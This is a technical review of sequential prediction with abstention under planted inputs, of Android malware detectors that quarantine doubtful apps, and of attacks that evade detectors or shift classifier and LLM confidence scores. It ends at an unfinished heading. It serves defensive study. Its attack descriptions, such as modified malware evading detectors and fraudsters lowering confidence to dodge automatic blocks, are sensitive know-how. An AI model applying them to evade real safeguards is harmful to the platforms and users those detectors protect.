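Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this as a game over T rounds. At the start, an adversary picks the distribution of ordinary inputs and the true labeling rule, which comes from a class that the system knows. In each round, the adversary either plants an input of its choice or lets an ordinary one be drawn from the distribution. The system sees the input, predicts or abstains, and then learns the true label, even if the input was planted.

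A system's error includes its mistakes and its refusals of ordinary inputs, or false abstentions. The system is never told which inputs were planted, so it can count its mistakes but not its false abstentions. As Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, it therefore cannot calculate its own error.

A system that must always answer does very badly in this game, even when the true rule is a single cut-off. Suppose the labels so far place the cut-off between 20 and 80. The adversary plants a file at 50, then keeps planting files at the middle of the remaining gap. For any deterministic scanner, some cut-off makes all these predictions wrong.

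The most cautious remedy is to abstain on every file in the gap between the highest known harmless file and the lowest known malicious one. Only one label is possible outside the gap, so this scanner never mislabels a file. It also makes few false abstentions. Among the first n ordinary files, at most two border the cut-off, and the newest can fall in the gap only if it is one of them. Ordinary files are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the chance of this is at most 2/n. Planted files don't raise this bound, because their labels are truthful and can only narrow the gap. Summing 2/n over 10,000 ordinary files gives an expected total of at most about 20 false abstentions.

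The same caution fails for intervals. As long as every label has been "harmless", any new file could lie in a tiny malicious interval, so the cautious scanner refuses every file it has not seen before. A scanner does much better if it calls every file harmless until its first mistake. That mistake shows it where the interval is, and it then has only two cut-offs to find. It makes one mistake and, by the same counting, at most about 40 false abstentions in 10,000 rounds.

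All the later algorithms are based on tracking which rules are still possible and predicting only when a mistake would rule out many of them.

If the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can measure how much a mistake would narrow the range of possible cut-offs. Suppose ordinary files are spread evenly over the scale, the cut-off lies between 20 and 80, and a file arrives at 30. If the file is malicious, the cut-off lies between 20 and 30, and if it is harmless, between 30 and 80. The scanner predicts "harmless", the label that leaves the wider range, so a mistake at least halves the range. Starting from the whole scale, 14 mistakes narrow the range to less than one ten-thousandth of the scale. The scanner can then abstain on every file in that range, and the expected number of false abstentions in 10,000 rounds is less than one.

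For other classes, Goel and colleagues replace the width of the gap with the probability that k random ordinary inputs could still take every combination of labels. For a class with VC dimension d, their algorithm makes at most about d² log T mistakes and 6d false abstentions on average over T rounds. They conjectured that the mistake bound could be proportional to d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved this conjecture in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* by combining all values of k in one measure. For 10,000 rounds, their bound is 32 mistakes per unit of VC dimension and two false abstentions in total.

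### The cost of not knowing what is ordinary

Few operators know the exact distribution of their ordinary inputs, and they cannot simply estimate it from past inputs, because those include planted ones. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, every system that doesn't know the distribution has a total error of at least order √T, compared with order log T for one that does.

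The proof uses a tree in which every node has 100 children when there are 10,000 rounds. Each rule marks a single path down from the root as malicious and everything else as harmless. The rules have VC dimension 1 because no two nodes can take every combination of labels. If one node lies below another, the lower one can be malicious only if the upper one is, and if they lie on separate branches, they cannot both be malicious.

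The adversary picks a path at random and divides the run into 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In the first block the inputs are random children of the root, in the second they are random children of the next node on the path, and so on. Exactly one of the 100 possible inputs in each block is malicious. The adversary also picks one block at random to leave ordinary and plants the inputs in the other 99, but all the blocks look alike to the system.

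When a new child appears and the malicious one has not appeared earlier, calling the new child harmless is wrong with probability at least 1/100. Refusing it is a false abstention with probability 1/100, the chance that this block is the ordinary one. Over the run, a system that always calls such inputs harmless makes about 63 mistakes on average, and one that always refuses them makes about 44 false abstentions. A system that knew the ordinary distribution could refuse everything in the other 99 blocks without any false abstentions, call everything in the ordinary block harmless, and make at most one mistake.

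The system falsely abstained on 44 of the 100 ordinary inputs in the 10,000 rounds. All the bounds in this model depend on the length of the whole stream, so they guarantee little to ordinary users when most of the stream is planted.

Some classes are easier. The cautious scanner for thresholds makes only about 20 false abstentions without using the distribution. Goel and colleagues had already found algorithms with an error of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, for every class of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first distribution-free guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension.

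Yu and Blanchard's method builds a separate predictor from every small set of past rounds, treating all the inputs in that set as ordinary. At least one set does contain only ordinary inputs, and its predictor works well. A voting procedure then does almost as well as that predictor without having to identify it. Against an oblivious adversary, the method makes on the order of T^(3a) mistakes and d²T^(1−a) false abstentions over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for any a between 0 and 1/3. Setting a = 1/4 makes both grow as T^(3/4), which is 1,000 each for 10,000 rounds if constants, d² and logarithmic factors are ignored.

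### The exact trade-off

Blanchard and colleagues give an algorithm that, against an oblivious adversary, makes on the order of T^a mistakes and dT^(1−a) false abstentions for any 0 ≤ a < 1. For some classes, no algorithm can improve on both rates. The table gives the figures for 10,000 rounds, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| a | Mistakes | False abstentions, d = 1 | False abstentions, d = 5 | Yu and Blanchard's false abstentions for the same mistakes, d = 1 |
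|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,642 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 2,154 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

The number of mistakes times the number of false abstentions is always dT, so an operator can choose the mix with the lowest total loss. If a mistake has a loss of 10 and a false abstention has a loss of 1, the best choice for d = 1 and T = 10,000 is about 32 mistakes and 316 false abstentions, for a total loss of 632. Allowing 100 of each would give a total loss of 1,100.

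The algorithm computes a number, called the potential, from the past inputs and their labels. Call a set of past inputs open if the labels of all the other past inputs still allow every combination of labels within the set. Each open set of k inputs adds β^k to the potential, where β is a small number that the operator chooses. The empty set always counts as open and adds 1. For each new input, the algorithm computes what the potential would become under either label. If both values are above three quarters of the current potential, it refuses to predict. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value, so a mistake always cuts the potential by at least a quarter.

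In the tree, only single inputs can be open, because the VC dimension is 1. Suppose β = 0.01 and the first m children of the root have all been harmless. Each of them is open, since the path could have gone through it, so the potential is 1 + 0.01m. If the next child is malicious, it becomes the only open input and the potential falls to 1.01. That is less than three quarters of the current value once m reaches 35. The algorithm therefore refuses the first 35 new children and labels later ones harmless.

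With thresholds, by contrast, the only open inputs are the two that border the gap. A new file in the gap replaces one of them, whichever label it has, so the potential stays the same. The algorithm therefore abstains on every file in the gap, just as the cautious scanner does.

When β = 0.01, each new input can raise the potential by at most 1%, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. Because the potential never falls below 1, at most 334 mistakes can occur over 10,000 rounds.

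To bound false abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues count the inputs in a given history that the algorithm would have refused if they had arrived last. With d = 1 and β = 0.01, this count is never more than 206. Ordinary inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the chance of refusing the i-th one is at most 206/i. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, the expected number of refusals is therefore at most about 1,000. The final version of the algorithm gives older inputs more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from this bound.

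These proven upper limits, 334 and about 1,000, are well above the two values of 100 in the table. The lower limits are much smaller, and Yu and Blanchard's version shows only that some adversary forces at least three mistakes or 50 false abstentions on average. The 2026 results establish exactly how errors grow with T and d, but the actual number of errors in a run of this length remains very uncertain.

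### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

A real attacker would probably watch the system and respond. The guarantees above already cover this when the ordinary distribution is known. Otherwise, the argument about reordering fails, because an adaptive adversary would have planted different inputs if the ordinary ones had arrived in a different order.

Blanchard and colleagues prove almost the same trade-off for classes that also have a finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different sets of remaining rules a few labels can produce. Linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a flat boundary, are one example. (They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, to improve parts of these proofs.) But the extra factors are large. For linear classifiers with p features over T rounds, both bounds include p⁵ log⁵ T. With two features and 10,000 rounds, that factor is about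 two million, far more than the number of rounds, so the bounds guarantee nothing at this scale.

Edelman and Goel give a bound of order T^(2/3) for two features, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 460. The bound grows faster with T but is more informative for short streams. No one yet knows whether a learner that doesn't know the distribution can learn every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary.

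As with the language-model method, the system may never learn the label of an input it refused. Goel and colleagues' algorithm for a known distribution keeps the same guarantee. With an unknown distribution, the labels that arrive are a biased sample, because they come only from rounds in which the system chose to predict. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm therefore stores every input without its label, rules out candidate rules only after a mistake, and periodically starts again with the full class. Against an oblivious adversary, the trade-off is the same, except that the false abstentions have an extra term of order d log³(2T). For 10,000 rounds and d = 1, this term is about 970, so here too the guarantee becomes useful only for much longer streams.

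### How far the assumptions hold

Truthful labels are the most fragile assumption. Suppose the true cut-off is 60 and an attacker gets one file at 90 labelled harmless. That label rules out every cut-off at or below 90, including the true one. The cautious scanner, which was supposed never to make a mistake, then wrongly calls every file between 60 and 90 harmless without abstaining.

Accidental errors in the labels cause similar trouble, because a single label can no longer eliminate a candidate rule. Heinzler's master's thesis at ETH Zurich gives the first theoretical analysis of planted inputs with noisy labels, but only for thresholds. It also corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs. In the batch model, Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can in general guarantee a combined rate of errors and false abstentions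 below the order of √η. With 1% label noise, that rate could therefore be around 10%.

The true rule must also belong to a known class that is small enough. The balanced bound of √(dT) is no better than T once d is as large as T. Neural networks with millions of adjustable weights can have VC dimensions in the millions, so the theory gives no useful bound for them until the stream is far longer than that. The guarantees also fail if the rule changes during the run. Goldwasser and colleagues note that assuming a fixed rule suits illegal images, where US law defines the category by the image alone, but only until the law changes.

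Ordinary inputs must not drift. Blanchard and colleagues' main algorithm allows the adversary to choose the whole collection of ordinary inputs, but requires them to arrive in random order. If harmless files instead moved steadily up the scale towards the cut-off, each one would be higher than any harmless file before it and would land in the gap, so the cautious scanner would decline to classify it.

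Computation time is a further obstacle. The potential is a sum over sets of up to d past inputs, and 10,000 inputs contain about 8 × 10^17 sets of five. Blanchard and colleagues describe all their algorithms as information-theoretic, meaning that they show how much a system could learn from the data but not how to do it in reasonable time. Rejectron is closer to practical use because it needs only a standard training routine, which it calls at most 1/ε times. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version of a related algorithm on handwritten letters. They trained the classifier on lower-case letters and tested it separately on a batch full of repeated errors and on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Accuracy was high, and most of the refused inputs were adversarial or capital letters.

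Of the applications these papers discuss, speculative execution in computer processors fits the sequential model best. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch before evaluating the condition. If it doesn't guess, it waits for the result. Evaluating the condition always reveals the correct branch, and waiting on a planted input is no slower than not guessing at all. But the class of rules would still have to be simple enough to compute with in the time available.

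Screening for explicit images suits the batch model. A platform can run its detector once a day, pass clusters of refused images to moderators and block those images afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the same for lung scans, where a group of unusual images could have pointed to COVID-19 even if reviewed later. They also say that nobody should use their method to classify gender from photographs. Commercial systems that do this are very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training data contained too few of them. A system that refused unfamiliar faces would mostly turn away people who were underrepresented in that data.

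Missile defence fits the model much less well, because engagements are few and refusing even a planted input can lead to deaths. Malware detection has enough inputs, but its labels can be late or wrong and its ordinary files change. Analysts also must spend time on every refused file, whoever sent it, so Kalai and Kanade's version, which has a penalty for each refusal, describes their work better than a model with no penalty for refusing planted files.

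## Android malware detectors that set doubtful apps aside

Malware detection is the clearest applied case of prediction against an opponent who adapts. Malware writers earn nothing from apps that app stores and antivirus companies block, so they keep changing their code to get past detectors. *HYDRA* (2026), a paper on Android malware, describes these changes as "intentionally adversarial", unlike natural drift in data.

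Apps also change a lot for reasons unrelated to detectors. Developers of harmless apps add features, and criminals find new ways to make money. When a detector misses a malicious app, its operator usually can't tell whether the author designed the app to evade detection or just wrote something new. Drift and attack are therefore hard to separate, and most measurements of ageing detectors mix the two.

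Researchers usually report a detector's performance as F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught:

F1 = 2 × malware caught / (2 × malware caught + false alarms + malware missed)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector flags 80 apps, 60 of them correctly. It has missed 40 malicious apps and raised 20 false alarms, so its F1 is 120/180, or 67%. Its accuracy is 94%, but a detector that labeled every app harmless would have an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of zero.

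In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 to measure how well detectors work on apps newer than their training data. They trained six models on features read from the apps' files. F1 was 88% to 92% when the test apps came from the same years as the training apps. It fell to 39% to 44% on later apps and to 28% to 36% when the gap was longer, although the results varied widely from one test period to another.

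### Quarantine and the analyst's time

A detector that can abstain classifies the apps it is confident about and quarantines the doubtful ones. Analysts examine and label the quarantined apps, and engineers use the labels to retrain the detector, often once a month. Some apps may go through slower automated tests before an analyst sees them.

Analysts' time limits how many apps a detector can refuse to classify. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. A detector that refused 15% of 10,000 apps would send 1,500 for review, about 19 times that capacity. The estimates date from 2019 and 2016, and a large app store can hire more analysts than an average company, but any operator has to decide how many refusals its analysts can handle.

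DRMD, the detector in that paper, learns this trade-off in training. It labels each app harmless or malicious, or refuses to classify it. Every refusal carries a fixed penalty. The detector also loses ten times the reward it would have earned if its label would have been right, and gains a tenth of the penalty it avoided if its label would have been wrong. With refusal allowed, its average F1 over the test years was about 14 points higher than the best comparison detector's, though the gain varied greatly between settings.

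### How Transcendent decides what to refuse

Most systems modify an existing detector so that it can abstain. Transcend, published in 2017, was an influential early example, and *Transcending Transcend* introduced its successor, Transcendent, in 2020. Both borrow calculations from conformal prediction but use them to judge a prediction the detector has already made, instead of producing a set of possible labels.

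Transcendent first gives a new app a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the app is for the class the detector assigned it. The main test used Drebin, a detector that records an app's features, such as permissions and web addresses, and separates malicious from harmless apps with a linear boundary. For such a detector, the score can be the negative of the app's distance from the boundary, so apps closer to the boundary count as more unusual.

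The system then compares this score with those of known apps in the predicted class:

p-value = known apps at least as unusual as the new one / all known apps in the class

Suppose the detector calls a new app malicious and places it 1.4 units from the boundary. Seven known malicious apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. Five of them are at least as close to the boundary as the new app, so its p-value is 5/7, or 0.714. Another app at a distance of 0.3 would have a p-value of 1/7, or 0.143.

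Each class has its own threshold, and Transcendent rejects a prediction whose p-value is below the threshold for the predicted class. If the threshold for "malicious" is 0.3, Transcendent accepts the first prediction and rejects the second. To set the thresholds, it tests many random pairs of thresholds on labelled apps and keeps the pair that gives the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of predictions.

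The detector must not have been trained on the labelled apps used for comparison. Transcend met this requirement by retraining the detector once for every app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time in the 2020 test. One version of Transcendent holds out one part of the data and took 11.5 hours. Another, which took about 36 hours, divides the data into ten parts, trains ten detectors that each leave out a different part, and accepts a prediction if most of them would.

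Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate only if the data are exchangeable, and drift violates that assumption. Transcendent treats an app's low p-value as a sign that the assumption has failed for that app. Transcendent therefore has no guaranteed error rate, and we can learn how well it works only by testing it.

### What refusal gained on apps from 2014 to 2018

The test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps. Transcendent trained and set its thresholds on apps from 2014, then was tested month by month on apps from the next four years without retraining. The table gives the average F1 over those 48 months.

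| Version | All apps, no refusal | Accepted apps | Refused apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part set aside | 44% | 76% | 0% |
| Ten parts, majority vote | 48% | 95% | 6% |

Refusing doubtful apps therefore greatly improved the predictions that remained. Thresholds on the detector's own probabilities did much worse, with an F1 on accepted apps of 39% for the first version and 53% for the second. The p-value's advantage probably came from where the thresholds were set, because within one predicted class, a p-value based on distance ranks apps in the same order as the distance itself.

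An F1 of zero on refused apps means that the detector would have missed every malicious app it refused. *Transcending Transcend* concludes that the detector would have misclassified all the refused apps, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps correctly classified as harmless, so it can't show how many harmless apps the detector quarantined unnecessarily.

The refusal rate began near the 15% limit and rose each year. Refusals averaged about 26 apps a day, well within an analyst team's capacity of 80, but the dataset was only a sample of the apps published in those years. Refusing the same share of 10,000 apps a day would mean almost 2,000 daily reviews. The researchers also tried thresholds that refused as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 80% or more on the 2014 data. The refusal rate then stayed below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps fell as the detector aged.

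The 2020 paper also found that the original test of Transcend had exaggerated the drift by training the detector on one collection of apps and testing it on another, which introduced a sudden change in the data. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 697 between the training and test malware, compared with an average of 190 in the new data. The larger difference would have made drifting apps easier to recognise and set aside.

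*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newer data have weaknesses too. The apps' dates came from a timestamp that attackers can easily alter and that newer Android development tools remove by default. Old malware also reappears years later, so a dataset ordered by creation date can misrepresent which apps a detector would have encountered in a given month.

How apps are labelled also affects detectors' scores. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on Transcendent's data and on another dataset from the same years, and all five had a higher F1 on the other dataset. A probable reason is that an app counted as malware there only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four in Transcendent's data. Malware that 15 products recognise is probably easier to detect.

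### AURORA: ten detectors over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework for testing whether a malware detector's confidence scores stay reliable over time. They first published it in 2025, and an October 2026 revision greatly extended the tests. The main dataset, Hypercube, comes from Chow and colleagues and contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. About one in ten counts as malware, meaning that at least two antivirus products flag it.

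The revision compares ten detectors and four configurations of Transcendent. Two of the detectors have two alternative confidence scores each, which makes 16 combinations. Each detector trained on the apps from 2021. From January 2022, it classified each month's apps, received correct labels for a fixed number of doubtful ones (50, 100, 200 or 400), and retrained. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

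A separate simulation tested refusal with the same monthly budget. For a budget of 400 refusals, each month's threshold was the level that would have produced 2,400 refusals over the previous six months. Setting the threshold this way requires no labels, unlike Transcendent's own threshold search. On average, 400 apps were 11.7% of those that arrived in a month.

Herzog and colleagues measure how well a score ranks errors by its shortfall from a perfect ranking, which Rabanser and Papernot call the selective-classification gap. AURORA averages the gap over all levels of coverage, so a figure of 5 means selective risk is, on average, 5 percentage points higher than it would be with a perfect ranking. The figure also depends on how many errors the detector makes, so comparisons between detectors are approximate.

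These are some of the results for a budget of 400:

| Detector and confidence score | F1, all apps | Average gap (points) | Share of errors among the 400 most doubtful apps | F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, probability | 43.5% | 5.4 | 30.6% | 43.6% |
| DeepDrebin, probability | 38.5% | 4.5 | 30.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (majority vote) | 38.4% | 4.7 | 26.7% | 45.4% |
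| HCC, probability | 39.1% | 5.4 | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| HCC, comparison with similar apps | 39.1% | 7.1 | 17.2% | 43.2% |
| CADE, distance from class centre | 38.3% | 8.2 | 18.0% | 42.5% |

DRMD had the highest F1 at every budget, but DeepDrebin, either alone or with Transcendent, always had the smallest gap. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. An operator who chose a detector by F1 would therefore not have got the one that best ranked its own errors. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older datasets. In only one of these did different methods lead on F1 and on ranking. On the other two, DeepDrebin led on both, with or without Transcendent.

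DRMD's average F1 rose from 33% with 50 analyst labels a month to 44% with 400. The comparison is not exact because the smaller budgets were tested in separate runs.

### Why refusal can lower F1

With a budget of 400, refusal lowered the F1 of accepted predictions for nine of the 16 combinations, and at smaller budgets for ten. F1 can fall even when refusal removes errors, so these declines do not necessarily mean that abstention failed.

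Suppose the detector that caught 60 of 100 malicious apps declines to classify the 50 apps it is least sure about. Of these, 30 are malware it had correctly flagged, 10 are harmless apps it had correctly passed, 5 are false alarms and 5 are missed malware. The error rate drops from 6% to 5.3% among the 950 apps it still classifies. But these include only 30 correct detections, with 15 false alarms and 35 missed malicious apps, so F1 falls from 67% to 55%.

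DeepDrebin shows the same pattern. Its F1 dropped by 7.4 points with refusal, but only 4.6% of the more confident half of its predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% of all predictions for a typical detector in the test. The malware it identified correctly but set aside was not lost, because an analyst would have examined it. Herzog and colleagues point out that F1 on accepted apps does not measure how well the detector and analysts do together.

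A rough calculation suggests that the reviews can still be worthwhile. In a month with 3,400 apps and an error rate of 8%, there are 272 errors. If 30.3% of them are among the 400 most doubtful apps, analysts find about 82, compared with 32 if they picked 400 apps at random. If each error counts as a loss of 10 and each review as a loss of 1, the reviews add 400 to the total loss and prevent 820. The other 190 errors are not reviewed. For all 16 combinations, the 400 most doubtful apps contained at most a third of a month's errors.

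Refusal raised F1 by 6 to 7 points for all four Transcendent configurations at a budget of 400, probably because they compare each app only with others in its predicted class. Known malware often lies close to the boundary, so a borderline detection looks fairly normal for its class and Transcendent keeps it. An equally borderline "harmless" verdict looks more unusual for its class, so Transcendent is more likely to refuse it, and refusing it can't lose a detection. F1 can rise this way even if the ranking of errors doesn't improve. The majority-vote version of Transcendent had almost the same average gap as plain Drebin (5.17 and 5.18), but its F1 on accepted apps was 38%, compared with 23% for Drebin.

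HCC, another neural network, makes the same predictions with either of its two scores, so comparing them separates the effect of the score from that of the detector. Replacing its probability with a comparison to similar training apps made the ranking worse but raised F1 on accepted apps from 26% to 43%. HCC also refused more apps with the second score, 16% of arrivals instead of 10%, which may explain part of the rise in F1.

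### When the most confident predictions are wrong

Errors do the most harm to this system when the detector is very confident, because no practical threshold will catch them. For DRMD, 13% of the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong, a higher rate than among its predictions overall. CADE, which measures how far an app lies from the centre of its class, had an error rate of 17% for its most confident 1%, and the rate stayed above the average for a random selection until coverage reached about 35%.

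CADE's score relies on errors lying far from the centre of a class, but a malicious app that shares most of its features with ordinary apps can lie close to the centre of the harmless class. A detector like Drebin has the same weakness. The more an app's features resemble those of harmless apps, the further it lies from the boundary on the harmless side, and the more confident the detector is. In the example with seven known apps, any app more than 2.0 units from the boundary gets a p-value of 1, so Transcendent would accept malware lying deep among the harmless apps.

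These errors are also hard to correct through retraining, because analysts review the doubtful apps and so don't see or label the confident mistakes. Some detectors are less affected, though. DeepDrebin's error rate was only 3.9% on the most confident quarter of its predictions.

### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't narrow the selective-classification gap, as the first section explained. Rabanser and Papernot break the gap down into its possible causes:

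gap ≤ unavoidable noise + model error + ranking error + sampling error + effects of imperfect training and shift

Unavoidable noise comes from apps whose class the features do not determine. Model error comes from using a detector too simple for the task, and sampling error comes from having few test cases. Ranking error is the accuracy lost when the detector accepts apps other than the ones on which it was most likely to be right, so recalibration can reduce it only by changing the order in which the detector ranks the apps.

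DRMD is right on 87% of its most confident 1% of predictions and on about 95% of the next 9%. Accurate probabilities would be lower for the first group than for the second, but a correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores can't achieve this. At best, it can give both groups the same probability, 94.5%, which is calibrated for the two combined but hides the difference between them.

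A correction that could reverse the order would help, but it would need labels for confident predictions, which the operator could get by reviewing some of the apps classified with high confidence. In a month with 3,400 apps, the most confident 1% would be 34 apps, with four or five errors among them. Reviewing these would find fewer errors per app than reviewing doubtful ones, but it would reveal a problem that the usual reviews miss.

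To test whether a ranking can improve, Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the original confidence scores do, it is using information that those scores lack.

### Decline over time

On Hypercube, every method lost F1 over the 30 months at every labeling budget, despite monthly retraining. With 400 labels a month, the typical loss was 0.8 to 1.6 points a month. Transcendent's four configurations lost F1 about as fast as the detectors they were built on.

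The rankings also deteriorated for 13 of the 16 combinations. Herzog and colleagues track the probability that a wrong prediction has a lower confidence score than a right one, which would be 50% by chance. For HCC's comparison with similar apps, this probability fell from 62% in the first six months to 48% in the last six. For the two Transcendent configurations that used DeepDrebin, it fell from 71% to about 60%, a faster decline than DeepDrebin's own.

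Even the number of refusals was difficult to control. The target averaged 11.7% of incoming apps, but most methods refused fewer, and using one of CADE's scores led to 24% being refused. An operator who had staffed for the target would have had idle analysts with most methods and a backlog with that score.

F1 did not decline this steeply on the older datasets, where it fell slowly, stayed level or rose. But F1 can rise while ranking gets worse. On one of these datasets, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while the probability of ranking an error below a correct answer fell from 76% to 46%.

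These tests are the best evidence so far on refusal under real drift, but they cover only Android apps, and the main comparison uses a single set of features. They also assume that analysts label apps immediately and correctly. Some of the malware was presumably written to avoid detection, but nobody was attacking these particular detectors. The results therefore show how refusal performed as malware evolved, but a targeted attacker could do more damage.

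### Training against deliberate evasion

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android detectors with automatically modified malware. On average, 79% of the malicious apps evaded detection within 20 attempts, even though the attacker saw only the detector's verdicts. The success rate rose to 89% for malware from two years after the detector's training data, and to 95% for malware from three years after. Drift therefore seems to make deliberate evasion easier.

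The usual defence is to add modified malware to the training data. This reduced the success of two attacks to 10% and 16%, even when the attackers had full access to the detector. But it lowered average F1 in the first month from 80% to 75%, although F1 over three years improved slightly. The protection also depended on knowing which modifications attackers could make. In another test, the defenders trained against only half of the available modifications. The stronger attack succeeded 9% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91% of the time when it could use them all.

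Routine retraining can undo this protection. When the researchers updated the hardened detectors with newly labelled apps, the detectors recovered accuracy lost to drift but became easier to evade. Including modified malware in each update preserved both accuracy and resistance to evasion.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found similar limits in a Windows detector designed to adapt to drift. An attack with full access to the detector always succeeded, and a more realistic one that used only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. Training the detector against these attacks reduced their success rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one gave no protection from the other. The first attack changed the detector's numerical inputs instead of a working program, so its success rate probably overstates what a real attacker could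 achieve.

Both studies measured attack success against detectors that had to classify every app. A detector that could abstain might send an analyst the apps that only just cross the decision boundary, unless attackers accounted for its abstention zone, as they do in the model by Alkarmi and colleagues.

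## Attacks on confidence scores and misuse of refusal

The attacks on malware detectors in the last section were meant to change the verdict. An attacker can also change only the confidence score, which is enough to undermine a system that uses the score to decide when to refuse. The attacker may be an outsider who tampers with inputs or the company that owns the system.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

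*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an early attack of this kind. The attack makes tiny changes to a classifier's input images that lower its confidence when its label is right and raise it when its label is wrong. The changes never alter the label, so accuracy stays the same.

One test used SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training when to abstain. The table gives the results for two versions on CIFAR-10.

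| Version | Coverage | Accuracy on all images, before and after | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 64.8% | 94.83% | 0.12% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 77.8% | 93.54% | 0.67% | 8.29% |

This is close to the worst possible result, because nearly every error is now among the accepted predictions. The ResNet18 version gets 5.17% of all images wrong. After the attack, it accepts 64.8% of images and gets 7.96% of those wrong, which is 5.16% of all images. Accepting images at random would give a lower expected error rate of 5.17% among those accepted.

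The attacker had full access to these two networks, but less access can be enough. Galil and El-Yaniv measured selective risk on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and averaged it over all levels of coverage. An attacker who could see only the labels one network produced raised this average from 7% to 46%. Averaging five such networks helped a little, but the attack still raised it from 6% to 38%.

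The attack requires the attacker to know, or guess well, which predictions are right, though some attackers can do without this. Galil and El-Yaniv describe one who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the model's confidence whenever it approves a loan. A lender that monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual.

*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as transactions between bank accounts. A fraudster could trade with a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts until the model's confidence that the fraudster's account is fraudulent drops from 99% to 60%. The label would still be "fraud", but the case would wait for human review instead of triggering an automatic block.

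On standard research datasets, their attack lowered confidence by 36 percentage points without changing labels. Altering links at random lowered it by 24 points, which suggests that much of the damage takes little skill. They also show that this kind of attack can make more accurate models more miscalibrated. With K classes, a perfect attack lowers every confidence score to 1/K, so the average calibration error becomes the accuracy minus 1/K. For a model with two classes and 95% accuracy, that is 45 percentage points.

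Language models that state their confidence in words are vulnerable too. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports attacks that lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, though the models tested are now old. The attacks often changed the answers as well, which makes them easier to notice.

### Monitoring, training and worst-case limits

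Operators can detect some of these attacks by monitoring calibration as well as accuracy. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised one ImageNet classifier's average calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any labels. An operator with enough labelled cases would be very unlikely to miss a change that large. But Emde and colleagues point out that if the operator withdraws a model whenever its calibration looks abnormal, an attacker can shut down the service by corrupting the scores.

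Training on attacked images substantially increases the error when there is no attack. On ImageNet, it limited the error to 13.5% under attacks of the same strength but raised the error without an attack to 9.0%. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way had an error of 20.7% without an attack, higher than the 18.8% that the worst attack caused in an ordinary network.

Another approach is to calculate how bad calibration could get if an attacker made any change below a certain size. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images. It sorts predictions into ranges of confidence and, for each range, adds together the gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images, an allowance for sampling error, and an estimate of how far a small change to an image could move the confidence.

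On familiar data, the actual gap stayed within the calculated limit for at least 90% of the ranges. Under distribution shift, this fell as low as 23% for one network. The limits were also very loose, differing from the actual gap by 32 to 50 percentage points on average for two of the networks, even on familiar data. It would not help a doctor much to know that a stated confidence of 90% could be wrong by 40 points.

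### Forcing a system to refuse

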